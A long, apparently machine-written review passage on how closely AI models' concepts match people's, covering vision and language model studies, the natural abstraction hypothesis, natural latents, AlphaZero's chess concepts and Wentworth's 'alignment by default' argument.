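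This doesn't show that imitating infants in particular helps the network. The researchers tuned the constants on a smaller dataset and describe the visual diet as an approximation. Training on a schedule that also moves from poor to good vision, but with invented timings, would test whether the human measurements add anything beyond that general progression.

### Mixing generative and discriminative training

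Researchers have long disagreed about whether *discriminative* or *generative* training produces more human-like vision. Discriminative training rewards a network for finding the right label, while generative training rewards it for modelling what pictures look like. Most comparisons can't isolate the effect of training because the networks also differ in design and data. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) changed only the balance between the two kinds of training.

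They used a kind of network in which the same scores serve both purposes. If $f_y(x)$ is the score that picture $x$ gets for label $y$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)}}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_{y} e^{f_y(x)}$$

Suppose one picture scores 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and another scores 2 and −2. The gap is 4 in both cases, so both pictures get a probability of 98% for "cat". But the sum of the exponentials of the scores is about 20 times as large for the first picture, so the network assigns it a much higher likelihood. Discriminative training depends only on the gap, while generative training also depends on the size of the scores. A weight $\alpha$ sets the mixture, from 0 for purely discriminative to 1 for purely generative training.

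Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks at 11 settings of $\alpha$ and compared them with people on six benchmarks. A mixture matched people best on all six. The best $\alpha$ was about 0.3 for agreement with ClickMe maps and 0.8 for predicting how people's labels divide on ambiguous pictures. It was between 0.5 and 0.6 for the other four: the similarity of damaged pictures, the perceived glossiness of surfaces, error consistency and shape bias.

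No benchmark favoured either extreme, but this is weaker evidence for mixtures than it sounds. Nine of the 11 settings are mixtures, so if the setting made no difference, a mixture would still come out best on all six benchmarks about 30% of the time. The real probability would be higher because four benchmarks used the same set of networks. A purely generative network also never learns the labels, so it can hardly do well on tests that require them.

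Shape bias rose steadily as the generative share of training increased, reaching almost 0.7 in the best mixtures. Chang Ortega and colleagues explain that a model can pick a label from texture alone, while a likely picture also has to make sense as a whole. Their results on gloss correct an earlier study, in which a generative network predicted human judgments better than a classifier of a different design. When the design was the same, networks with purely discriminative training predicted those judgments better than networks with purely generative training, and networks trained on a mixture did best.

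### Does agreement with people cause the benefits?

Several of these methods make networks both more human-like and more useful, but gLocal's results show that human-likeness can't fully explain the gain in usefulness. The naive transform and gLocal gave CLIP almost the same odd-one-out accuracy, yet accuracy in learning from five examples differed by more than 22 percentage points. How each transform affected the details that THINGS doesn't test mattered far more than the small difference in agreement with people.

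In unadjusted models, too, there is no simple relationship between agreement with people and the ability to learn from few examples. In 2023, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured both in 491 vision models, using human similarity judgments to assess agreement. Models with high or low agreement learned better than those in between, as the researchers had expected from an information-theoretic analysis. A network can therefore learn from few examples even if it organises images quite differently from people. Making such a network moderately more human-like could make it worse at this, but a comparison between existing models can't show what would happen to one model during training.

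Controls that remove the human information give more direct evidence. In the gLocal study, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each human choice with a different object from the same triplet. The resulting transforms either had no effect or did serious harm. This rules out the possibility that extra training on triplets helps regardless of which choices are used. But because the replacement choices were deliberately wrong, the control doesn't show that human choices work better than some other sensible way of organising objects.

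AligNet's control is a stronger baseline, because the teacher without human choices still gives reasonable answers. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested learning from one example, the human-adjusted teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. Most of the improvement over the original networks appeared with either teacher, so that part came from the teacher's other knowledge and the method of transferring it.

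The human choices had a distinct effect on how the students organised pictures. With the unadjusted teacher, photographs of the same kind of thing moved further apart, apparently because of differences such as colour versus black and white. The researchers took the 200 pairs on which the two versions of a student disagreed most and asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures were in content. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the human-adjusted version and at −0.12 with those from the other. But the researchers told participants to ignore superficial visual features, so the experiment tested agreement about meaning, not about similarity in general.

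Even the unadjusted teacher reflects some human concepts, because SigLIP learned from pictures with text that people had written. The control therefore measures only what the THINGS choices add, and may understate what human structure contributes overall. The controls also leave open whether the benefit depends on matching the similarities people perceive. To test this, researchers could take similarities from WordNet's hierarchy instead of from people's choices and keep the rest of the procedure the same. If the students learned new categories just as well, the benefit would come from having a sensible hierarchy.

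## Whether larger and more capable models have more human-like concepts

Developers usually improve their models by making them larger and training them on more data, not by adding human similarity judgments. If size alone brought models' concepts closer to people's, methods such as AligNet would matter less with each new generation.

The effect of size is hard to isolate because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too. They have often been trained on more data, score higher on tests and have had more *post-training*, the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Suppose that post-training raises a model's match with people from 0.2 to 0.4, and that size has no effect. If a quarter of the small models and three quarters of the large ones have had post-training, the small models will average 0.25 and the large ones 0.35, so size will seem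 to help.

### Size and instruction tuning in 77 language models

Studdiford and colleagues tried to separate these influences in their study of 77 open language models, which had between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. They first related each property of the models to the Procrustes score, their measure of the match with people. Then they put all the properties into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant:

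| Property of the model | Correlation with the match | Coefficient in the joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | – | 0.13 |
| Length of the embeddings | 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Longest text the model accepts | 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads per layer | 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Number of parameters | 0.45 | not significant |
| Number of layers | 0.41 | not significant |
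| Amount of training text | 0.33 | not significant |

Attention heads combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers process each word separately. Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor. A tuned model scored about 0.13 higher than an otherwise similar untuned one. When the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words, the difference was 0.235.

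The number of parameters added nothing significant to the joint regression, but this doesn't mean that size is irrelevant. The regression already included the properties that largely determine size. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the number of parameters is roughly

$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the length of the embeddings. With 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, this gives about 6.4 billion. Once a regression holds $L$ and $d$ constant, much less variation in $N$ remains. The results suggest that models with longer embeddings match people better, and such models also tend to be larger. To separate width from size, researchers could compare wide, shallow models with narrow, deep ones that have the same number of parameters.

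Four of the models were available at several stages of post-training, which allows a cleaner comparison because size and earlier training stay the same. Developers train a model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks whose answers a program can check:

| Model | Before post-training | After example answers | After better and worse answers | After checkable tasks |
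|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |

All four models matched people better after post-training than before it, but OLMo 2 7B lost most of its improvement in the last stage, and Llama 3.1 8B got worse in the first. The larger of the two OLMo models scored higher at every stage, which is some evidence that size helps. But after training on example answers, the smaller model matched people better than the larger one had before any post-training.

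Post-training may improve these scores without changing a model's concepts. Studdiford and colleagues inferred the similarities between concepts from each model's answers, so a model that often misunderstood the question would score badly even if its concepts were well organised.

### Why GPT-5.4 scored below some open models

Among the open models, those with higher scores on standard tests generally matched people better. The correlation was 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied and difficult problems, but only 0.36 for MuSR, which tests reasoning in several steps. Studdiford and colleagues added GPT-5.4 to estimate how well a very capable model could do. It reportedly scores 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet some open models with much lower scores matched people better. The FastText word embeddings, which are far smaller than any of the language models, matched people notably well.

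FastText may have had an advantage because the researchers seem to have compared its embeddings with the human ones directly, whereas they took the language models' similarities from the models' answers. When Xu and colleagues used internal representations instead of answers, LLaMA3-70B matched people better than FastText did on all three tests. FastText's good result therefore doesn't show that language models contain less information about how objects relate.

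GPT-5.4's result is harder to explain. The model may separate categories too sharply. Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction tuning moved items of the same category closer together and different categories further apart. This could improve the match with people up to a point and then worsen it, since *Too Categorical to be Human* found that models separate emotions more sharply than people do. But the researchers didn't test whether this happened in GPT-5.4.

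Greater capability also can't make up for information the models weren't given. People judged photographs, while the models read only names, and the models matched people less well on words with several meanings. One of the 128 items was "bow", and a model can't tell from the word alone that the photograph showed a knot with two loops.

### Answers improve with size more than representations do

*Cat, Rat, Meow* compares what models answer with how they represent the same words. It covers 32 models, with 270 million to about 9 billion parameters. For the human data, people read a word and chose which of two others was closer to it in meaning. The study used 2,539 of these triplets, each with at least 17 judgments.

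They obtained one choice from a model's representations, by taking the word with the higher cosine similarity to the first. For the instruction-tuned models, they also asked the question in a prompt. These are the shares of choices that matched the majority of people, where guessing gives 50% and the average person scores 82%:

| Instruction-tuned model | Representations | Answers |
|---|---|---|
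| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 82% |

The smallest Qwen model represented the words about as well as the largest, but its answers were no better than guesses. Only 4% of them were invalid, so trouble with the answer format explains little of the gap. The model seems to have had the relevant information but been unable to use it to answer. Larger models were better at using it. This may also explain part of the 0.45 correlation between size and human-likeness in the study of 77 models, because that study relied on answers.

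The flat scores for representations could partly be a ceiling effect. Many triplets were easy, such as one that required choosing whether "watermill" or "fingerlike" was closer to "waterwheel", so even small models had little room to improve. The researchers also reported the score from each model's best layer, chosen on the same triplets, which makes the scores slightly too high.

The researchers also used a finer measure, testing whether models preferred one word more clearly when people agreed more strongly. The correlation was below 0.4, which left more room for improvement, but larger models did no better.

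Instruction tuning raised the Qwen models' representational scores from 66% or 67% to between 78% and 80%, but the Llama models gained only one or two points. Some of Qwen's gain may come from the test, which gave the tuned models each word inside a chat template and the untuned models the word alone.

### Uneven gains across kinds of meaning

Models can match people better overall while barely improving on some properties. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five language models rate 766 Mandarin words on ten properties. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models, so the researchers used a rough ranking of capability: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

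Agreement with people rose with the models' capability ranking for eight of the ten properties, including perception, space and social content, but didn't rise significantly for emotion or animacy. The researchers also compared how the ten properties related to one another in people's and models' ratings. The more capable models again matched people better, but the ranking explained only 16% of the variation. All four later models matched people clearly better than GPT-3.5 did, so much of the trend may come from that one model.

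The result for emotion may mean that there was little room for improvement. Emotion was rated from very negative to very positive, and GPT-3.5 had already matched people closely on a similar scale for English words in the study by Xu, Peng and colleagues. The result for animacy looks more like a real difference between models and people. Animacy was distinct from the other properties in the models' ratings, while space was the most distinct in people's ratings. Chlapanis and colleagues also found uneven results in newer models, whose ratings matched people's well for the senses but poorly for movement.

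These studies provide little evidence about the most capable models. GPT-4.1 is the newest model that Hong and colleagues tested, and *Cat, Rat, Meow* includes no model larger than about 9 billion parameters. For GPT-5.4, Studdiford and colleagues give only an overall score on 128 objects. They didn't measure how its internal representations compare with its answers, or how post-training changed it. Researchers would need to make the same measurements on later models to tell whether these trends continue.

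### Larger vision models and small visual differences

In early comparisons of vision networks, size had little effect on how well they predicted people's odd-one-out choices. Larger networks can be worse at predicting how people judge fine visual differences. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) studied models from a collection of more than 50,000 Vision Transformers trained with different settings to classify images.

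They used 25 photographs, each damaged in 24 ways at five strengths. As in their study of CLIP during training, they compared people's ratings of the damaged photographs with how far the damage moved each photograph's embedding.

Larger models matched people less well. Using 13 million different training pictures instead of 1.3 million made little difference when the total number shown stayed the same. Showing the same pictures more often reduced the match, especially in the largest models. So did stronger *data augmentation*, which alters training pictures but keeps their labels, and stronger *regularization*, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

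Hernández-Cámara and colleagues attribute the effect of repetition to overfitting, or learning details peculiar to the training pictures. But overfitting can't easily explain the other results, because augmentation and regularization are supposed to prevent it. Another explanation is that a classifier learns to ignore damage that doesn't change the label, which also fits their results for CLIP. A network that learned to ignore changes of colour but not blur would treat an ugly colour shift as less serious than a faint blur. This would also explain why the more accurate classifiers matched people less well. Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people in which parts of a picture networks rely on, but training networks on maps of the parts people rely on removed it.

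### Stronger reactions without better agreement

In image and video generators, the effect of model size depends on what is wrong with a picture. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) tested 25 generators with pairs of pictures. In some pairs, one face had its eyes and mouth turned upside down. In others, a computer-generated scene had the wrong shadows, reflections or lighting. People rated how natural each picture looked.

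Fukiage added noise to the original and altered pictures, measured how badly each model removed it, and used the difference as the model's reaction to the alteration:

$$u = L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

where $L$ is the model's average prediction error. A model agrees with people if $u$ is largest for the alterations that look most unnatural to them.

Larger models generally agreed better with people on both the faces and the scenes as a whole. The clearest case is the JiT family, whose models were trained only on ImageNet. Their agreement on faces rose with size, and the largest model reached a correlation of 0.58. The other generators differ in design and training data as well as size, so comparisons among them are less informative about the effect of size.

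For reflections, larger models reacted more strongly to errors but agreed no better with people about which errors were worse. Colour errors show how this can happen. When a cube's reflection was slightly the wrong colour, people's average reaction was 1.73 on a standardised scale, rising only to 2.25 when the colour was very wrong. For the five generators that agreed best with people on the scenes, the median reaction rose from 0.48 to 2.48. People already found a small mismatch clearly wrong, while the generators treated it as minor, and making all of a generator's reactions stronger wouldn't correct this difference.

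### Whether people can understand capable models' features

A model could also become more capable by using features that people find hard to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six Vision Transformers. Two were ordinary classifiers of different sizes. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were about the same size as the larger classifier but were trained with newer methods.

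The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in each model. They showed people nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant regions marked. People then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture or described the feature in words. In the clicking task, where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100, the larger classifier scored 86 and the smaller one 80.3. The other four models scored between 71 and 79.7. Their features were harder to locate than those of a classifier of similar size, even though these four models did better on ImageNet.

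Colin and colleagues conclude that task performance and interpretability are unrelated, but six models are too few to establish this. A correlation across six models has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The correlations between ImageNet accuracy and the three interpretability measures ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, so there could be a trade-off that the study was too small to detect.

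Zimmermann and colleagues had also concluded, from an earlier study of nine vision models, that more capable models aren't necessarily easier to interpret. They asked people to choose which of two new pictures activated a feature. Colin and colleagues found that people could partly do this by elimination. When the example pictures revealed almost nothing about the feature, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a Vision Transformer. Subtracting these baselines from the original scores of 83% and 80% makes the Vision Transformer the more interpretable of the two.

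Among the six models, those that better matched human similarity judgments on THINGS also had features that were easier to locate (a correlation of 0.84). But there was no significant correlation between how easy a model's features were to locate and how well it matched human judgments about close variations of the same picture (−0.41). Matching people on broad similarity is evidently different from matching them on fine detail, which helps explain why studies of model size reach conflicting conclusions.

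A larger network may place a clear photograph of a cat and a noisy copy of it closer to dogs and further from lorries than a smaller network does, which improves its match with people on broad similarity. It may also give the two photographs almost the same embedding, which worsens its match with people, who can see the noise. If the model can answer questions, it may get better at saying which photograph looks worse, even if its embeddings stay the same. Training one family of models at several sizes on the same data, and testing each model's broad similarities, its sensitivity to noise and its answers to questions, would show how much of each change comes from size.

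## The natural abstraction hypothesis

Models and people may share concepts because the structure of the world makes some concepts more useful than others. "Tree", for example, may be such a useful grouping that almost anything that learned about forests would use it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides it into three claims.

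### Three separate claims

*Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary of the system contains everything about it that matters far away. A gear is made of a huge number of jostling atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox we only need to know how far the gear has turned. If balls bounce around in a sealed box, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until the details are useless for prediction. The number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box stay the same, so an observer can usefully track these instead.

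*Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that many kinds of learner would find and use nearly the same summaries.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. The world might have short summaries that people mostly ignore, or people might use them while a machine with other goals doesn't. Wentworth therefore proposes a different experiment for each claim. To test abstractability, researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how much information about one part reaches distant parts. To test human-compatibility, they would check whether that information matches concepts people recognise. To test convergence, they would train various learners on a simulation with known summaries and look for those summaries inside the learners.

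Comparing models with people doesn't replace these experiments. If a vision model and a person both group beagles with poodles, their agreement doesn't show that the grouping captures the information that matters far away. *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research area, estimates that the area has between one and ten full-time researchers, and most of the work it lists is theoretical.

### Natural latents

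The theory has made the most progress on how one agent's concepts relate to another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, treat a concept as a *latent variable*, a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observed parts of the world. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. One is *mediation*, which means that the parts are independent once we know $\Lambda$:

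$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other is *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Suppose that a coin comes up heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and that both types are equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, takes a break, and flips it another 1,000 times. If we don't know the type, the first run tells us something about the second. After 712 heads in the first run, we would expect about 700 in the second instead of 500. But if we already know that it is a 70% coin, we expect 700 whatever happened in the first run, so the type meets the mediation condition. It also meets the redundancy condition almost perfectly, because a 70% coin practically never gives fewer than 500 heads in 1,000 flips. Other summaries of the same flips fail one condition:

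| Summary | Makes the runs independent? | Can we work it out from either run? |
|---|---|---|
| The type of coin | Yes | Yes, almost always |
| Every flip in the first run | Yes | No, only from the first run |
| The fact that it is a coin | No | Yes |

Suppose that Alice thinks about the type of coin, while Bob memorises the whole first run and uses it to predict the second. Bob can still work out Alice's concept from his own. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it can be computed from *any* latent that makes the two parts independent. The two runs share the information about the coin's type, so anything that accounts for all they share must include that information.

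They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. For example, if Alice thought about the exact number of heads in the first run, and Bob had memorised only the second run, he couldn't work out her number.

Most real cases meet the conditions only approximately. If the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, no run would be long enough to estimate it exactly. 1,000 flips are usually enough to estimate it to the nearest tenth, but the rounded figure leaves out some information that the runs share, such as whether the bias is 0.68 or 0.72. Coarser rounding makes the figure easier to recover but leaves out more of this shared information.

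The theorem allows for such errors and measures them in bits of entropy:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Here $\Lambda$ makes the parts independent with an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$, and either part reveals $\Lambda'$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, $\Lambda$ is the bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and $\Lambda'$ is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first run. The second run leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about $\Lambda'$, because the answer is in doubt mainly when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The bias makes the runs exactly independent, so $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

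### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts, agree on where one part ends and the other begins, and have latents that explain everything the parts share. The guarantee is also useful only where a natural latent exists, and sometimes none does. A cat's ear and its tail each reveal that the animal is a cat, but knowing it's a cat doesn't make them independent, because a Siamese ear still makes a Siamese tail more likely.

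Two large groups of cats fit the theory better. What cats are generally like then corresponds to the coin's bias, since we can learn it from either group. Wentworth makes a similar point about trees in the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. If only one tree survived, most of its DNA wouldn't help predict anything far away, but the DNA that many trees share can be a natural abstraction.

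Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem shows that one agent's concept can be translated into another's, not that both agents use that concept. Bob could work out the type of coin from the flips he memorised, but he may never do so. Wentworth and Lorell give a plausible but informal argument, separate from the proof, that a system with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent.

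The assumption of equal predictions is also strong. A person and a network might make the same predictions about ordinary photographs but different ones about adversarial examples. The theorem guarantees nothing about inputs on which their predictions differ.

### Do concepts depend on sensors and goals?

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. Suppose two otherwise identical systems explore the same place, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one. Only the one with the colour camera will form a concept of blue.

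Goals could have the same effect. The essay describes a game on a six-by-six grid, where players move a cursor to flip squares between black and white. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. If both have to use a short program, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". A player with unlimited memory might form none of these concepts and instead store an instruction for each square.

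We could rescue the hypothesis by limiting it to systems with similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals. But it would then come close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

In a detailed reply, a commenter rejects most of these limits, arguing that sensors and goals matter less as systems become more capable. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. A system that can pursue many goals will need nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, while a narrower one can manage with a few. In principle, a system could do without these abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

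The grid is also a poor test of the hypothesis. Its squares start with random colours, so no part of the board contains information about any other part. "Top half" therefore isn't a natural abstraction of the board by Wentworth's definition. The game shows that goals can create concepts, but not that a learner would ignore natural abstractions where they exist.

Still, the reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Whenever two systems fail to converge, a defender can say that at least one of them wasn't general enough. The claim that natural abstractions are *discrete*, with no continuum of slight variations between them, would be easier to test. Researchers could train many networks on gradually changing goals and see whether the networks' concepts change abruptly or smoothly.

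People's concepts also vary, even though their brains are much alike. One comment on Wentworth's 2021 post describes how traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had just as much trouble with maps drawn from above. People can evidently think about the same voyage in at least two useful ways.

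Another commenter therefore distinguishes *useful* abstractions, of which the same situation may have several, from *unique* ones. Wentworth answers the general worry about differences between people by arguing that they can learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. But this doesn't explain why they consider so few meanings. The world may limit the options, or human brains may be similar enough to favour the same ones.

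### Shared pressures instead of natural concepts

The *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, a more cautious alternative from 2026, also holds that different learners often arrive at the same concepts. It explains this the way biologists explain the resemblance between sharks and dolphins. They evolved similar bodies because both have to move quickly through water, but also because both have a spine. Squid, which have no spine, look very different even though they hunt in the same sea.

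Learners also all face pressure to describe the world briefly. An exact physical description of an apple would take around $10^{25}$ numbers, but for many purposes a learner can treat the apple as one object with a position and a momentum. Aliens might therefore share our concepts of objects and numbers. They would be more likely to share our concept of a promise if they had studied people.

The two hypotheses predict different results from *optimization*, a search for the input that best fits a model's concept. If "apple" is a natural abstraction that the model has learned, the search should find something that people also recognise as an apple. If the model and people agree only because they faced similar pressures, the search may find an input on which they disagree. Adversarial examples are such inputs, although those that fool multi-resolution classifiers make more sense to people.

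A defender of natural abstractions could answer that an image classifier is too narrow to have found the natural concept. This answer would be more convincing if general-purpose models with very different designs became harder to fool as they became more capable, without special training for it. The convergent abstraction hypothesis also has a weakness, since its supporters can use "similar pressures" to explain almost any result unless they say in advance which pressures matter.

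### Copying or rediscovery?

Models may also agree with people because they learned human concepts from human data. As evidence of convergence, Wentworth and Lorell cite the observations that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can interpret and that separately trained networks resemble one another. But most of the networks that researchers study learned from text, labels or photographs that people made. A commenter on the 2021 post points out that training a model to predict English captions strongly favors learning the concepts of English speakers.

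Training without captions doesn't remove this influence. Self-supervised models often learn from ImageNet, which researchers built by searching for pictures of named categories. The photographers also chose what was worth photographing and often put it in the middle of the frame. Their cameras record roughly the colours that people can see.

Copying can produce agreement by itself. Ramidi and Scharp point out, for example, that "dragon" has much the same position in English and Portuguese embeddings, close to the words for "serpent" and "monster". No learner could have observed a dragon, so the similarity must come from what people say and write about dragons. Models may still learn about trees partly from the world, but agreement alone doesn't show how much.

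One way to test whether models copy human categories or rediscover them is to change the categories and keep the world the same. GPT-4's use of two basic words for blue in Russian is a small example, which suggests that models follow the language when they name colours. A stronger test would be to train networks on ordinary photographs with labels that cut across the usual categories, such as one label for cats and kettles and another for dogs and spoons. If the networks still represented cats as more similar to dogs than to kettles, that similarity couldn't have come from the labels.

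Researchers could also remove as much human influence from the training data as possible. They could train a model only on video that nobody had aimed or selected, such as recordings from cameras attached to wild animals. If this model matched people's odd-one-out choices as closely as a model trained on ImageNet does, copying from people would be a poor explanation for the match.

### Comparisons with other primates

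Animals don't learn from captions, so concepts they share with people are harder to explain as copies of human ones. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 trained networks with macaques, US adults and children, and members of the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. All of them did three matching tasks, in which they saw a picture and chose another that went with it. The tasks covered similarity of appearance and meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between things.

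The more abstract the task, the more the networks' and monkeys' choices differed from those of US adults. But the networks' internal similarities shared structure with those of every human group. Learning from language was one of several factors that affected how well a network matched people. These results fit the idea that simple visual concepts come from the world and more abstract ones partly from human culture. However, the conference summary doesn't report how large these effects were, and the networks had learned from data that people selected.

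Another experiment tested more directly whether human categories are easy for an animal to learn. Three macaques learned to drag pictures into one of two boxes by a hidden rule, such as animate versus inanimate, for a juice reward. They learned such rules within a few days and applied them to new pictures, though they failed to learn some of the more abstract ones. When the researchers assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly. Networks trained only on pictures predicted the monkeys' choices better than networks that had also learned from language, which were better at predicting people's choices.

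The evidence on geometry is less consistent. In an earlier experiment, people picked out the odd shape more easily among regular figures such as squares, but baboons showed no such advantage even after extensive training. Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2026 that a team led by Jessica Cantlon had tested baboons and macaques with a shape-matching game. Cantlon concluded that monkeys, children and adults think about geometric relationships in fundamentally the same way.

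Shared concepts among primates would be limited evidence for convergence, because monkeys and people inherited similar eyes and brains from common ancestors. Finding that octopuses sort objects as people do would be stronger evidence, because their eyes and brains evolved largely independently of ours.

### What AlphaZero learned without human games

The chess program AlphaZero comes closer to a learner without human data, because it learned only by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts emerged in its internal activity during training. AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from human games, although people did invent the rules of chess.

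A search for human concepts can't show how many other concepts a network has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that human players didn't already have. They extracted candidates from AlphaZero's internal activity and kept those that were teachable and new compared with human play. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters through example positions, and the grandmasters got better at solving such positions.

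The result supports one part of the hypothesis and counts against another. People had studied chess for centuries without finding these concepts, so the useful summaries of a chess position aren't exactly the ones people use. Yet people could learn at least some of them, as Wentworth's view would lead us to expect. Schut and colleagues had already discarded the candidates that were hard to teach, so AlphaZero may have many other concepts that no grandmaster could learn.

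In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a difference in another grandmaster-level program. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from its deeper layers. The program may start with features that people recognise and choose its moves using others. The deeper layers might also contain the human concepts in a form that is harder to read. To find out, researchers could remove a human concept from the early layers and see whether the program's moves got worse.

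## From shared concepts to alignment by default

The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns what a learner represents, whereas alignment depends on what a system tries to bring about. Wentworth connects them in *Alignment By Default* (2020), which asks whether AI systems could end up with human values if developers just keep adding data and computing power and keep whatever seems to work. We can set out his argument as three premises:

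1. A powerful learner trained only to predict its data comes to represent human values, or something very close to them, in a simple form.
2. Further training on what people want makes that representation the system's goal.
3. The results stay good when a capable system pursues that goal hard.

Wentworth gives premise 1 a probability of about 70%. If it is true, he gives further training a 10% to 20% chance of producing an aligned system. Multiplying these gives 7% to 14%, and his overall estimate is about 10%. He roughly halves that estimate for the long run, because people would have to rely on the system to align its successors without a sure way to tell whether it was aligned itself.

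Wentworth doesn't appear to have revised the 10% estimate. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* puts the chance at around 30% because of recent advances in AI, though its author had generally agreed with Wentworth's estimate before.

### Values and the things people value

A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, but no part of it would stand for their values. It would lack what Wentworth calls an *embedding* of values in the model, meaning a way to pick them out. (Earlier sections used the word for lists of numbers.) A neural network can't track every molecule, so it has to rely on summaries. Some networks have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees, and Wentworth expects something similar for values.

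Wentworth argues that human values can be natural to summarise even if they are an accident of evolution. A tree is also a messy product of evolution, yet the concept "tree" still summarises what we can learn from one tree about others. He compares people's values to a tree's branching pattern, which is a property of a natural abstraction rather than an abstraction of the same kind as "tree".

He later narrowed this claim in a comment, saying that the 70% applied to the *things people care about* and raising it to at least 85%. He was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. The original essay gives the 70% for human values, so the higher figure is for a weaker claim. A model could represent children, pain and forests just as people do without representing how much of one thing people would give up for another.

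It is also unclear what form a representation of values would take. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a utility function, which puts every outcome on one scale, loses the hierarchical structure of values. For example, a mother may value money only because it buys medicine for her child. A list of how much she values each thing wouldn't show that money would matter less to her if the medicine were free. Wentworth also doubts that human values are a utility function, and admits that researchers might not recognise the right representation if they found it.

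### Do models agree with people about values?

Two people can agree that a sheep is more like a goat than a cake and still disagree about whether it's wrong to eat the sheep. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects an AI's concepts to match human ones to some extent on the purely predictive aspects of the natural world. That would include the concept of a sheep, but not obviously the concept of wrongness. Good scores on tests such as THINGS therefore don't establish premise 1, and researchers have to investigate values directly.

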